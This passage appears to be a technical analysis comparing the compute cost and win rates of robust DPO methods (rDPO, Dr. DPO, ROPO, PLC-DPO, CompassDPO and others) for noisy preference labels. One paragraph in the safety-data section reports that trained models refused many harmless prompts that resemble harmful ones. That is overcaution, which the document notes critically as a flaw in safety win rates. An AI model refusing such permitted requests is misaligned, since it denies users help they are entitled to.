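The single line is enough only if the whole batch goes through the model together. Developers usually split a batch that does not fit into memory and add up the gradients of the parts. Applying the Dr. DPO formula to each part separately would weaken the method, just as small batches do. An exact version needs no extra pass through the model. The program can keep one sum of the values of exp(h/β′), where h is the log-likelihood of a recorded label, and another of their gradients. At the end of the batch,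 it divides the sum of gradients by the sum of values and multiplies the result by −β′.

Any large saving over rDPO must therefore come from fewer runs. The default β′ = 1 needs only one run, but Wu and colleagues concede that some applications may need a search, and trying four values of β′ takes 26N, the same as for four values of ε. They also call manual tuning of DPO's own β "time-consuming and impractical for regular use", an objection that applies equally to β′ where the default does not work well.

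A fixed flip rate would save the same runs. A developer who sets ε to 0.1 and trains once uses 8N of computation, and Wu and colleagues refer to 0.1 as the default flip rate in rDPO's experiments. The difference in computation between an untuned Dr. DPO and a tuned rDPO therefore comes from the tuning policy. Either default could reduce quality, but both need the same amount of computation.

### ROPO's filtering rounds

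After a pass through the data, ROPO computes the loss of every pair, which takes 2N FLOPs per token if the reference probabilities are stored. The model then generates three new responses for each of the 20% of pairs that ROPO drops. If these are as long as the old ones, generating them and scoring them with the reference model adds 1.2N FLOPs per token of the full dataset. Each filtering round takes about 3.2N FLOPs per token, or 40% of the compute for a one-pass DPO run.

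Three training passes with two filtering rounds come to

3 × 6N + 2N + 2 × 3.2N = 26.4N,

almost exactly the cost of a search over four flip rates with one pass each. Plain DPO with three passes would cost 20N. The real difference is probably larger than the count suggests, because a model generates text one token at a time, which uses a GPU less efficiently than scoring finished text.

ROPO's extra passes raised its win rate from 58.4% after one pass to 78.0% after three when Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR with 20% of the labels flipped. In their ablation on Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, most of the gain came from the ROPO loss, which adds almost no computation to a training step. Replacing the DPO loss with it raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Filtering contributed less, raising the win rate to 88.1%, and adding new responses lowered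 it to 87.7%.

ROPO also has settings to choose, and Liang and colleagues considered three values of α and three shares of pairs to drop. If they tried every combination, they did nine runs, each with its own filtering rounds. With three passes per run, a search of this size would take about 222N of compute per token, or 28 times as much as one DPO run. They found that results changed little with α over the range they tested, and they recommend dropping 20% of pairs, so most users could reasonably skip the search.

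The ROPO paper describes the method as efficient in computation and memory because it uses no external model. That claim is fair in comparison with filters that need a separate reward model, but it gives ROPO no advantage over rDPO or Dr. DPO, which don't need one either.

### Learned weights and trial updates

The trial updates in PACMR-DPO, the method that Qu and colleagues propose, make each training step much more expensive. Suppose that the second batch, which it uses for the consistency test, is as large as the training batch:

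| Part of the step | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Trial update on the training batch | 6N |
| Second batch with the original prompts, forward only | 2N |
| Second batch with paraphrased prompts, forward and backward | 6N |
| Training losses at two nearby parameter settings, forward only | 4N |
| Real update on the training batch | 6N |
| Total | 24N |

Running the reference model on the original and paraphrased prompts adds 4N, for a total of 28N, or 3.5 times the compute of DPO. The confidence filter and a smaller second batch would reduce this, but even with a tiny second batch the total would still be about 18N. The test also requires machine-translating each of its prompts twice.

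Besides avoiding second derivatives, PACMR-DPO saves computation and memory by training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The trial updates need temporary copies of the trained parameters. A copy of all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, but a copy of the LoRA matrices takes less than 0.1 GB at the size Qu and colleagues chose. LoRA also reduces the computation in the backward pass, but it does so for every method, so PACMR-DPO still needs about 3.7 times as much computation as DPO with LoRA.

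The fixed weight σ(m) takes almost no compute. Learning the weights instead changed the win rate against DPO by between −0.4 and +11.8 percentage points, relative to the fixed weight, across two tasks and three flip rates. The gain was at least ten points in two of the six settings and at most seven in the other four.

The method also requires setting a confidence threshold. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, the win rate was 61.6% at a threshold of 0.60 but only 50.9% at 0.70. On the dialogue data with the same flip rate, 0.70 worked better. Searching over three thresholds with the larger second batch would take 76N of compute per token, almost three times as much as searching over four flip rates.

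PACMR-DPO requires extra computation but no clean labels. Qu and colleagues also trained a version that tests its weights on clean preference pairs, which they describe as costly to obtain. The version without clean labels had the higher win rate in four of six settings, so the extra computation can replace extra annotation, at least when labels are flipped at random.

### Separate models that check the labels

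The compute PerpCorrect needs depends on the size of the separate model that checks the labels. Checking every pair once with a model as large as the policy takes 2N per token. Three checks of the whole dataset would add 6N to DPO's 8N, not counting the retraining between checks. A model one tenth as large would reduce this addition to 0.6N. PerpCorrect also needs an initial set of clean pairs.

Reward models can also check labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Binghai Wang, Rui Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained several reward models on the same preferences and used their combined votes to measure how strong each preference is.

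Training a reward model the same size as the policy for one pass takes 6N FLOPs per token, where N is the policy's parameter count, and scoring the data with it takes 2N. Five such models add 40N to the 8N of plain DPO, which makes the total six times as large. Reward models one tenth the size would add only 4N. A developer can train and run the models one after another, so the ensemble need not take more memory than DPO. The developer can also reuse the scores to train several policies on the same data, which spreads the added compute across them.

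### Methods that reuse the margin

RE-PO adds only one number per annotator, which it updates after each batch from margins that DPO has already computed, so a run takes about 8N FLOPs per token. Recording who gave each label takes little effort if the developer plans for it before collecting labels.

The method in *PLC-DPO* also uses the existing margin as evidence and needs no extra labels or models. In the paper's experiments, it and the competing methods each made a single pass through the data. It again takes about 8N operations.

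Tuning PLC-DPO could take a lot of compute. Two temperatures, a maximum correction strength and a confidence exponent control its correction, and trying three values of each in every combination would take 81 runs and 61 times the compute of one DPO run. Such a search appears unnecessary, because one fixed set of values averaged a 60.5% win rate against DPO in experiments across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark.

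Removing parts of the method to reduce the number of settings can lower the win rate. Without the initial plain-DPO phase and the confidence setting, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average win rate on four test sets fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly worse than DPO. Removing the tie state lowered it by only 1.4 points.

The compute RW-DPO needs depends on the length of its initial DPO fit. Training DPO for a full pass, computing all the margins and then training for another full pass takes 8N + 2N + 6N = 16N, twice the compute of plain DPO. Each further round adds 8N. If the initial fit is a short phase of a single run, as in the language-model experiments by Luo and colleagues, and the margins come from the training batches, the total stays close to 8N.

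### The price of repeated labels

A developer can also pay annotators to measure the flip rate instead of searching for it. If comparing two responses takes two minutes, checking 400 pairs takes about 13 hours and, at a flip rate of 20%, estimates the rate with a standard error of two percentage points. Labeling 1,000 pairs a second time, which is enough to estimate the rate from agreement between annotators, takes about 33 hours.

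In the 7-billion-parameter example, the search over four flip rates needs seven more GPU-hours than a single run. Collecting the 400 labels takes 13 hours, so it is cheaper only if a GPU-hour costs almost twice as much as an hour of annotation. For the run with ten times the parameters and tokens, the search needs 700 more GPU-hours but the labelling time stays the same, so labels are cheaper unless an hour of annotation costs more than 53 GPU-hours. Experts may need longer for each pair and charge more, but the number of labels does not grow with the model or the dataset.

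Collecting repeated labels for every pair is much more expensive. Two extra labels on each of 20,000 pairs take 1,333 hours, about eight months of full-time work for one person. RGPO requires these labels to be collected unless they already exist, and so does DPO-PRO if it takes its soft scores from human votes.

A language model can provide second labels for less. A judge with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^17 operations to process 1,000 pairs of 1,000 tokens each, which is one eighth of the computation in one DPO run of the smaller example. Processing all 20,000 pairs takes as much computation as two and a half runs. Measuring the judge's error rate still requires some trusted human labels.

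### Costs side by side

The table compares each approach with one pass of plain DPO on the same data. "Calculated" means the figure follows from the operation count, and "stated" means the method's developers made the claim without giving a figure. None of the entries is a measured running time.

| Approach | Operations per token | Relative to one DPO run | Extra models or labels | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
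| rDPO, cDPO or UDPO with a fixed rate | 8N | 1 | None | Calculated |
| The same with four candidate rates | 26N | 3.25 | Held-out labels or a judge | Calculated |
| rDPO with a rate from 400 trusted labels | 8N | 1 | About 13 hours of annotation | Calculated |
| Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 | 8N | 1 | None | Calculated; stated as negligible overhead |
| Dr. DPO with four values of β′ | 26N | 3.25 | Held-out labels or a judge | Calculated |
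| RE-PO | 8N | 1 | Annotator identities, if available | Calculated |
| PLC-DPO | 8N | 1 | None | Calculated; stated as needing no extra supervision |
| RW-DPO with a short initial DPO phase | 8N | 1 | None | Calculated |
| RW-DPO after a full DPO run | 16N | 2 | None | Calculated |
| PerpCorrect, three checks with a model of equal size | More than 14N | More than 1.75 | One model and some clean pairs | Calculated |
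| PACMR-DPO | 18N to 28N | 2.25 to 3.5 | A machine translator | Calculated |
| ROPO, three passes | 26.4N | 3.3 | None | Calculated; stated as efficient |
| DPO with five reward models of equal size | 48N | 6 | Five models | Calculated |

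## What the direct comparisons show

When rDPO does badly in a test, the cause may be a wrong flip rate or a weakness in the method. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues ruled out a wrong rate by flipping a share of the labels themselves and giving rDPO and cDPO the exact figure. rDPO then did better than plain DPO, but clearly worse than two methods that judge each pair separately. Other comparisons often don't state the rate rDPO assumed, so they are weaker evidence of how much knowing the rate helps.

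### rDPO with the correct rate

The flips were random, as rDPO assumes. Luo and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for two passes through 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and repeated each run with three random seeds. Each trained model answered 2,000 prompts. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, compared the answers with those of DPO models that had trained equally long on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% therefore means that a method did as well as DPO without added flips.

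| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average, 10 to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 40.7% |
| cDPO, correct rate | Same as DPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 36.8% |
| rDPO, correct rate | Same as DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 54.1% |

The order of the first three methods fits the theory, since rDPO restores the margins that flips shrink and cDPO shrinks them further. But rDPO recovered a smaller share of the lost points as the flip rate rose. Plain DPO lost 4.1, 8.3 and 15.5 points at the three flip rates, and rDPO recovered 3.5, 4.9 and 5.5 of them, or 85%, 59% and 35%.

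rDPO still lost ten points at 30% flips, and estimation error cannot explain that loss. Flips also destroy information. By the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)², these 19,852 pairs carry about as much information as 3,200 clean ones. But PLC-DPO and RW-DPO trained on the same labels and reached 54 and 55%, so lost information cannot explain all of rDPO's loss. rDPO's unbounded reward for larger margins is another possible cause, but this experiment does not test it.

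The result supports the view that rDPO has weaknesses beyond the difficulty of estimating ε. Knowing ε gave an average gain of 4.6 points over assuming that no labels are flipped. The gain over a rough guess is probably smaller, but Luo and colleagues did not run rDPO with an incorrect ε above zero.

### The errors that were already in the data

The "correct" rate in this test counts only the flips that the researchers added, but UltraFeedback already contained errors. *PLC-DPO* reports that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 disagreed with the recorded label on 22.9% of 8,000 unaltered UltraFeedback pairs. Some of these disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes or matters of taste. If all the disagreements were labelling errors, randomly flipping 20% of the labels would bring the total error rate to 34%.

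In that case, rDPO with an assumed rate of 20% would leave a residual flip rate of (0.337 − 0.2)/0.6 = 22.9%, the same as the error rate in the original data. At best, it can be expected to match DPO trained on the original data, for a win rate of 50%. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO don't have this limit, because they can also respond to labels that were wrong from the start. Both scored above 50% without added flips. rDPO might have done so too with a positive assumed rate, but the comparison doesn't include that case.

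This somewhat biases the comparison against rDPO, though probably not enough to change the order. If we subtract the gains that PLC-DPO and RW-DPO made without added flips, they still lead rDPO by 10 and 12 points at 30% flips.

### One pass gives a different picture

After one pass through the data, knowing the flip rate barely changed the win rate. Against the same two-pass reference, the win rate averaged over the three flip rates was 30.0% for DPO, 30.4% for rDPO and 29.3% for cDPO.

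A likely reason is that the three losses are nearly equivalent while margins are small. At a margin of 0 and ε = 0.2, every label has a gradient weight of 0.5 in DPO, 0.83 in rDPO and 0.3 in cDPO. The corrections therefore rescale the gradient by the same factor for correct and flipped labels, and AdamW, the optimizer in the training recipe that Luo and colleagues followed, largely cancels such a rescaling. The losses behave differently only once the margins have grown, which happens slowly with a β of 0.01. Comparisons that stop after one pass may therefore miss most of a correction's benefit or harm.

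The pair-level methods were also not robust to added flips after one pass. Without added flips, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO had win rates of 48.5% and 48.8%, about 11 points above DPO's 37.8%. At 30% flips, their win rates fell by 16 to 17 points, to 32.6% and 31.6%, while DPO's fell by 11, to 26.4%. At this stage, they outperformed DPO even without added noise, but noise reduced their lead. Their win rates stopped falling as the flip rate rose only in the second pass.

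Luo and colleagues attribute the change to sharper margins, which make it easier to tell which labels are wrong. The share of labels flagged by RW-DPO that were actually wrong rose from between 17 and 42%, depending on the flip rate, to between 24 and 50%. Luo and colleagues also used different settings for one and two passes, so the comparison is not exact for RW-DPO.

### Where the corrections land

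Even after two passes, RW-DPO had reduced the weight of only 30 to 31% of the flipped labels. It had also reduced the weight of 11 to 13% of the unflipped labels.

The model's limited accuracy explains much of this. After training with RW-DPO, it ordered only 61 to 64% of clean test pairs in line with their labels, so it contradicted more than a third of the labels on unaltered pairs. Suppose it agrees with 65% of the original labels on the training pairs, and 20% of those labels are flipped. Of all the labels, 28% are then unflipped but contradicted and 13% are flipped and contradicted, so fewer than one in three contradicted labels is a flip. At this flip rate, 40% of the labels RW-DPO acted on were flips, because it acted only on stronger contradictions.

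Luo and colleagues also measured how much weight each method shifted to the reversed label, and how much of that shift fell on flipped pairs.

| Flip rate | RW-DPO, average correction | RW-DPO, share on flipped pairs | PLC-DPO, average correction | PLC-DPO, share on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| 20% | 4% | 43% | 12% | 20% |
| 30% | 5% | 51% | 10% | 30% |

PLC-DPO applied its correction to flipped pairs exactly as often as it would have at random, but its win rate matched RW-DPO's. A high win rate is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the errors. The measurement of where the correction was applied uses PLC-DPO's final model, so it could miss better targeting earlier in training, before the model had fitted some of the wrong labels.

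The results in *PLC-DPO* are mixed. With 20% random flips, the weight that the method assigned to the flipped state over the whole run was higher for a randomly chosen flipped pair than for a randomly chosen unflipped pair 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In another experiment, the flips were concentrated on hard pairs, and this percentage was 29% at a flip rate of 5%, 37% at 10%, 49% at 20% and 59% at 30%. *PLC-DPO* emphasises the rise, but the method did no better than guessing at flip rates up to 20%, and much worse at the lowest rates. This could happen if the model already misranked many hard pairs, because their flipped labels would then agree with the model.

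Still, reversing labels contributes to PLC-DPO's results. On UltraFeedback without added flips, removing the flipped state lowered its average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 51.6%. The reversals may correct errors in the original labels, or they may strengthen preferences that the model already has and the judge happens to share. On unaltered pairs, the weight for the flipped state predicted where Skywork-Reward-V2 disagreed with the label, with a score of 78% on the same scale. Because that reward model also judged the answers, the win rate cannot show which explanation is right.

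### PLC-DPO against the other robust methods

PLC-DPO had the highest average win rate, 60.5%, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. A method labelled rDPO came second with 55.5%, but that ranking depends on one dataset, HH-Golden, which replaces the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data with better answers. rDPO averaged 78.9% on HH-Golden and 47% over the other 42 combinations, where it did slightly worse than DPO.

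It is also doubtful whether this baseline is the rDPO of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. *PLC-DPO* attributes the baseline to a 2024 paper by Ryan Park and colleagues on separating length from quality in DPO, and does not report an assumed flip rate for it. If the baseline is a length correction, its results are not evidence about the value of knowing ε.

The comparison with ROPO and Dr. DPO does not have this problem. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained for one pass on UltraFeedback with flipped labels. Its answers to the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark were then judged against those of a model trained with DPO on data without added flips.

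| Method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

With 80 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is almost 6 points, before counting differences between training runs, which can be large. When *PLC-DPO* compared three runs of plain DPO with one fixed DPO run on this benchmark, the average win rate was 41.3% with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. The 5-point gap between PLC-DPO and ROPO at 30% flips could therefore be due to chance, but the 28-point gap to Dr. DPO is probably not.

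ROPO's results on another dataset, Nectar, show that a robust method can do worse than DPO when the labels are good. ROPO won only 25.9% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same labels when no flips were added, but 69.3% when 30% of the labels were flipped. PLC-DPO's win rate rose from 50.0% to 72.3%. ROPO normally discards a fifth of the pairs whatever the noise level, which may partly explain its poor result on the original data.

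The choice of judge also affects the results. For a 7-billion-parameter model on the Vicuna prompts, the win rates against DPO were 76.9% for PLC-DPO and 71.9% for ROPO when Skywork-Reward-V2 was the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers, they were 61.3% and 55.0%. The methods ranked in the same order, but PLC-DPO's lead over DPO shrank by more than half.

### Flipped labels in safety data

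*CompassDPO* tests similar methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that records which of two responses is safer. It trains Pythia-2.8B, an older model with 2.8 billion parameters, for one pass on 26,874 pairs. GPT-4.1 mini judges whether the model's answer is safer than the dataset's preferred response. The model won 40.2% of these comparisons before any preference training.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Share of the gain from training lost at 30% |
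|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 60% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 50% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 56% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 26% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 24% |

Dr. DPO leads rDPO by 10.9 points without added flips and by 10.0 points with 30% flips. Most of its lead must therefore come from something other than resistance to the added flips. Dr. DPO lost slightly more to them than rDPO did, 4.5 points against 3.6.

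However, comparing absolute losses favors the weaker methods. Plain DPO, for example, gained only 4 points from training, so it had little to lose. Dr. DPO and CompassDPO kept about three quarters of their gains from training, and the other methods kept about half or less. The percentages for DPO, cDPO and rDPO are rough because each win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

*CompassDPO* runs its baselines with the settings that the original papers recommend. For rDPO, that suggests an assumed flip rate of 0.1, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose for the helpful-harmless data. If the rate stayed at 0.1 when 30% of labels were flipped, a residual flip rate of 25% would remain. In that case, the small difference between rDPO and DPO at that noise level is unsurprising, and it does not measure how rDPO would have performed with the correct rate.

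Newer models trained on the unaltered labels gave rDPO a much larger advantage.

| Model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% | 72.9% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 59.5% | 82.1% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8% | 67.7% | 82.7% | 88.9% | 90.2% |

rDPO gained 7 to 13 points over DPO, and the gains carried over to other safety benchmarks. On four of them, two safety classifiers marked an average of 4.0% of rDPO's answers as unsafe for Llama-3-8B, compared with 22.9% for DPO. These gains may come from correcting labelling errors in PKU-SafeRLHF. They may also come from rDPO's larger gradients and larger target margins, which push the model further towards safe answers in a short run. cDPO has smaller target margins and did worse than DPO on all three models, as either explanation would predict.

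A safety judge also rewards refusals, even unnecessary ones. *CompassDPO* reports that Llama-3.2-3B had high refusal rates on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, whichever method it was trained with. The model refused more of these prompts when trained with CompassDPO than with DPO, and more still with Dr. DPO. A higher safety win rate therefore does not always mean that a model learned the intended preference more accurately.

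### The earlier results for rDPO and Dr. DPO

rDPO did well in the 2024 experiments that introduced it. On film reviews from IMDb with 40% of the labels flipped, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues measured a reward of 0.99 for rDPO, compared with 0.88 for DPO. It also improved on DPO with the original labels of the helpful-harmless dataset.

Wu and colleagues then compared rDPO with Dr. DPO on the helpful-harmless data, again with Pythia-2.8B. They measured how often each model's ranking of test pairs matched the labels, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset.

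| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO came first in every column, but its accuracy does not show that it resists flips better than rDPO. It led rDPO by 1.9 points without added flips and by 1.7 points at 40%, much as in the *CompassDPO* experiment. Wu and colleagues take the lead on the original data as a sign that the dataset already contains wrong labels. That is plausible, but a method that improves training for some other reason would produce the same result.

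The win rates are harder to explain, because Dr. DPO's rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, and rDPO's rose slightly. Random flips add no information about which answers are better, so the increases must come from chance or from some other effect of training that raises win rates when GPT-4 is the judge.

Wu and colleagues do not state in their main text which flip rate ε they gave rDPO. rDPO with ε = 0 is the same as DPO, but the two methods' results differ on the original labels, which suggests that ε was positive there. Wu and colleagues mention 0.1 as the default in earlier rDPO experiments. If they used that value throughout, rDPO at 40% flips had a residual flip rate of 37.5% and corrected very little of the noise. Its worse performance than Dr. DPO would then reflect the choice of ε more than the method.

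Accuracy and win rate, which ranked DPO and rDPO differently, also rank the other methods differently in the two-pass test by Luo and colleagues. Average accuracy on clean test labels was 66.2% for cDPO, 65.2% for DPO, 64.6% for rDPO, 63.0% for RW-DPO and 62.4% for PLC-DPO. This is almost exactly the reverse of the win-rate order. One of the two measures must be misleading about which method is best, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

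Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-13B, the largest model in any of these comparisons, but give no flip rate for these runs. Dr. DPO had a win rate of 63.7%, rDPO 60.5%, DPO 59.1% and cDPO 53.5%.

### Which comparisons isolate the flip rate

An experiment can measure the value of knowing ε only if it trains DPO and rDPO in the same way, flips a known share of the preference labels at random, and sets rDPO's ε to that share. Of these comparisons, only the one by Luo and colleagues clearly meets all three conditions.

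| Comparison | Rate given to rDPO | What a difference between rDPO and DPO can show |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | The exact share of added flips | The value of knowing the added rate |
| *PLC-DPO* | None stated, and possibly a different method | Little about the flip rate |
| *CompassDPO* | Recommended setting, probably 0.1 | The effect of one fixed guess |
| Wu and colleagues | Not stated in the main text | The effect of an unknown setting |

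Even the first of these is limited to one small model and one dataset, and all methods share a learning rate that may suit some losses better than others. Luo and colleagues chose RW-DPO's cut from three values using one of the runs with 20% flips, while PLC-DPO used a fixed preset. This tuning probably made little difference, because all three cuts gave win rates within 0.1 points of each other in that run.

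The same method can perform very differently in different papers. Dr. DPO was the best method in the paper that introduced it and a strong second in *CompassDPO*, but in *PLC-DPO* it averaged only 50.3% against DPO. RE-PO improved on its starting models when Cao and colleagues tested it, but averaged 49.2% in *PLC-DPO*. Differences in data and training recipes may account for this. But the new method came first in each of these papers, though RW-DPO led by only 0.1 points. Researchers know their own method best and have more reason to find settings that suit it.

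### Tests on naturally occurring errors

In every win-rate comparison with added flips, the flips are random and independent of content, which favours methods that assume uniform flips. Comparisons on unaltered labels are closer to practice, but the results for rDPO are mixed. On the helpful-harmless data, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found that it improved on DPO. On the same dataset, Wu and colleagues found that its accuracy was slightly higher than DPO's but its win rate was 2 points lower. On PKU-SafeRLHF, rDPO beat DPO by a wide margin for the three newer models but by only 2 points for Pythia-2.8B.

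*PLC-DPO* also treats the helpful-harmless data as naturally noisy. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average win rate against DPO was 56.5% for PLC-DPO, 53.1% for ROPO and 46.7% for RE-PO. The responses in this dataset are old, and many are worse than what the model could already write. Every method eventually made the model worse as training continued, but PLC-DPO delayed the decline. After 45% of training, its win rate on prompts from the same dataset was 87.8%, compared with 62.0 to 73.8% for the other methods. The delay may be due as much to protection against poor text (pointwise noise) as to protection against wrong labels.

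*PLC-DPO* tested its method on real disagreement between annotators, using 10,461 pairs from MultiPref without further training. The average weight for a tie was 0.081 where annotators were unanimous, 0.090 where they were divided and 0.100 where a tie was the most common vote. The weights are in the expected order, but the differences are small. The test measures how the method classifies pairs, not whether the trained model gives better answers.

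None of these experiments measured the error rate of the natural labels against trusted labels and then gave rDPO that rate. The 4.6-point gain from knowing ε therefore applies to random flips that researchers added, and the gain on real annotators' errors has not been measured.
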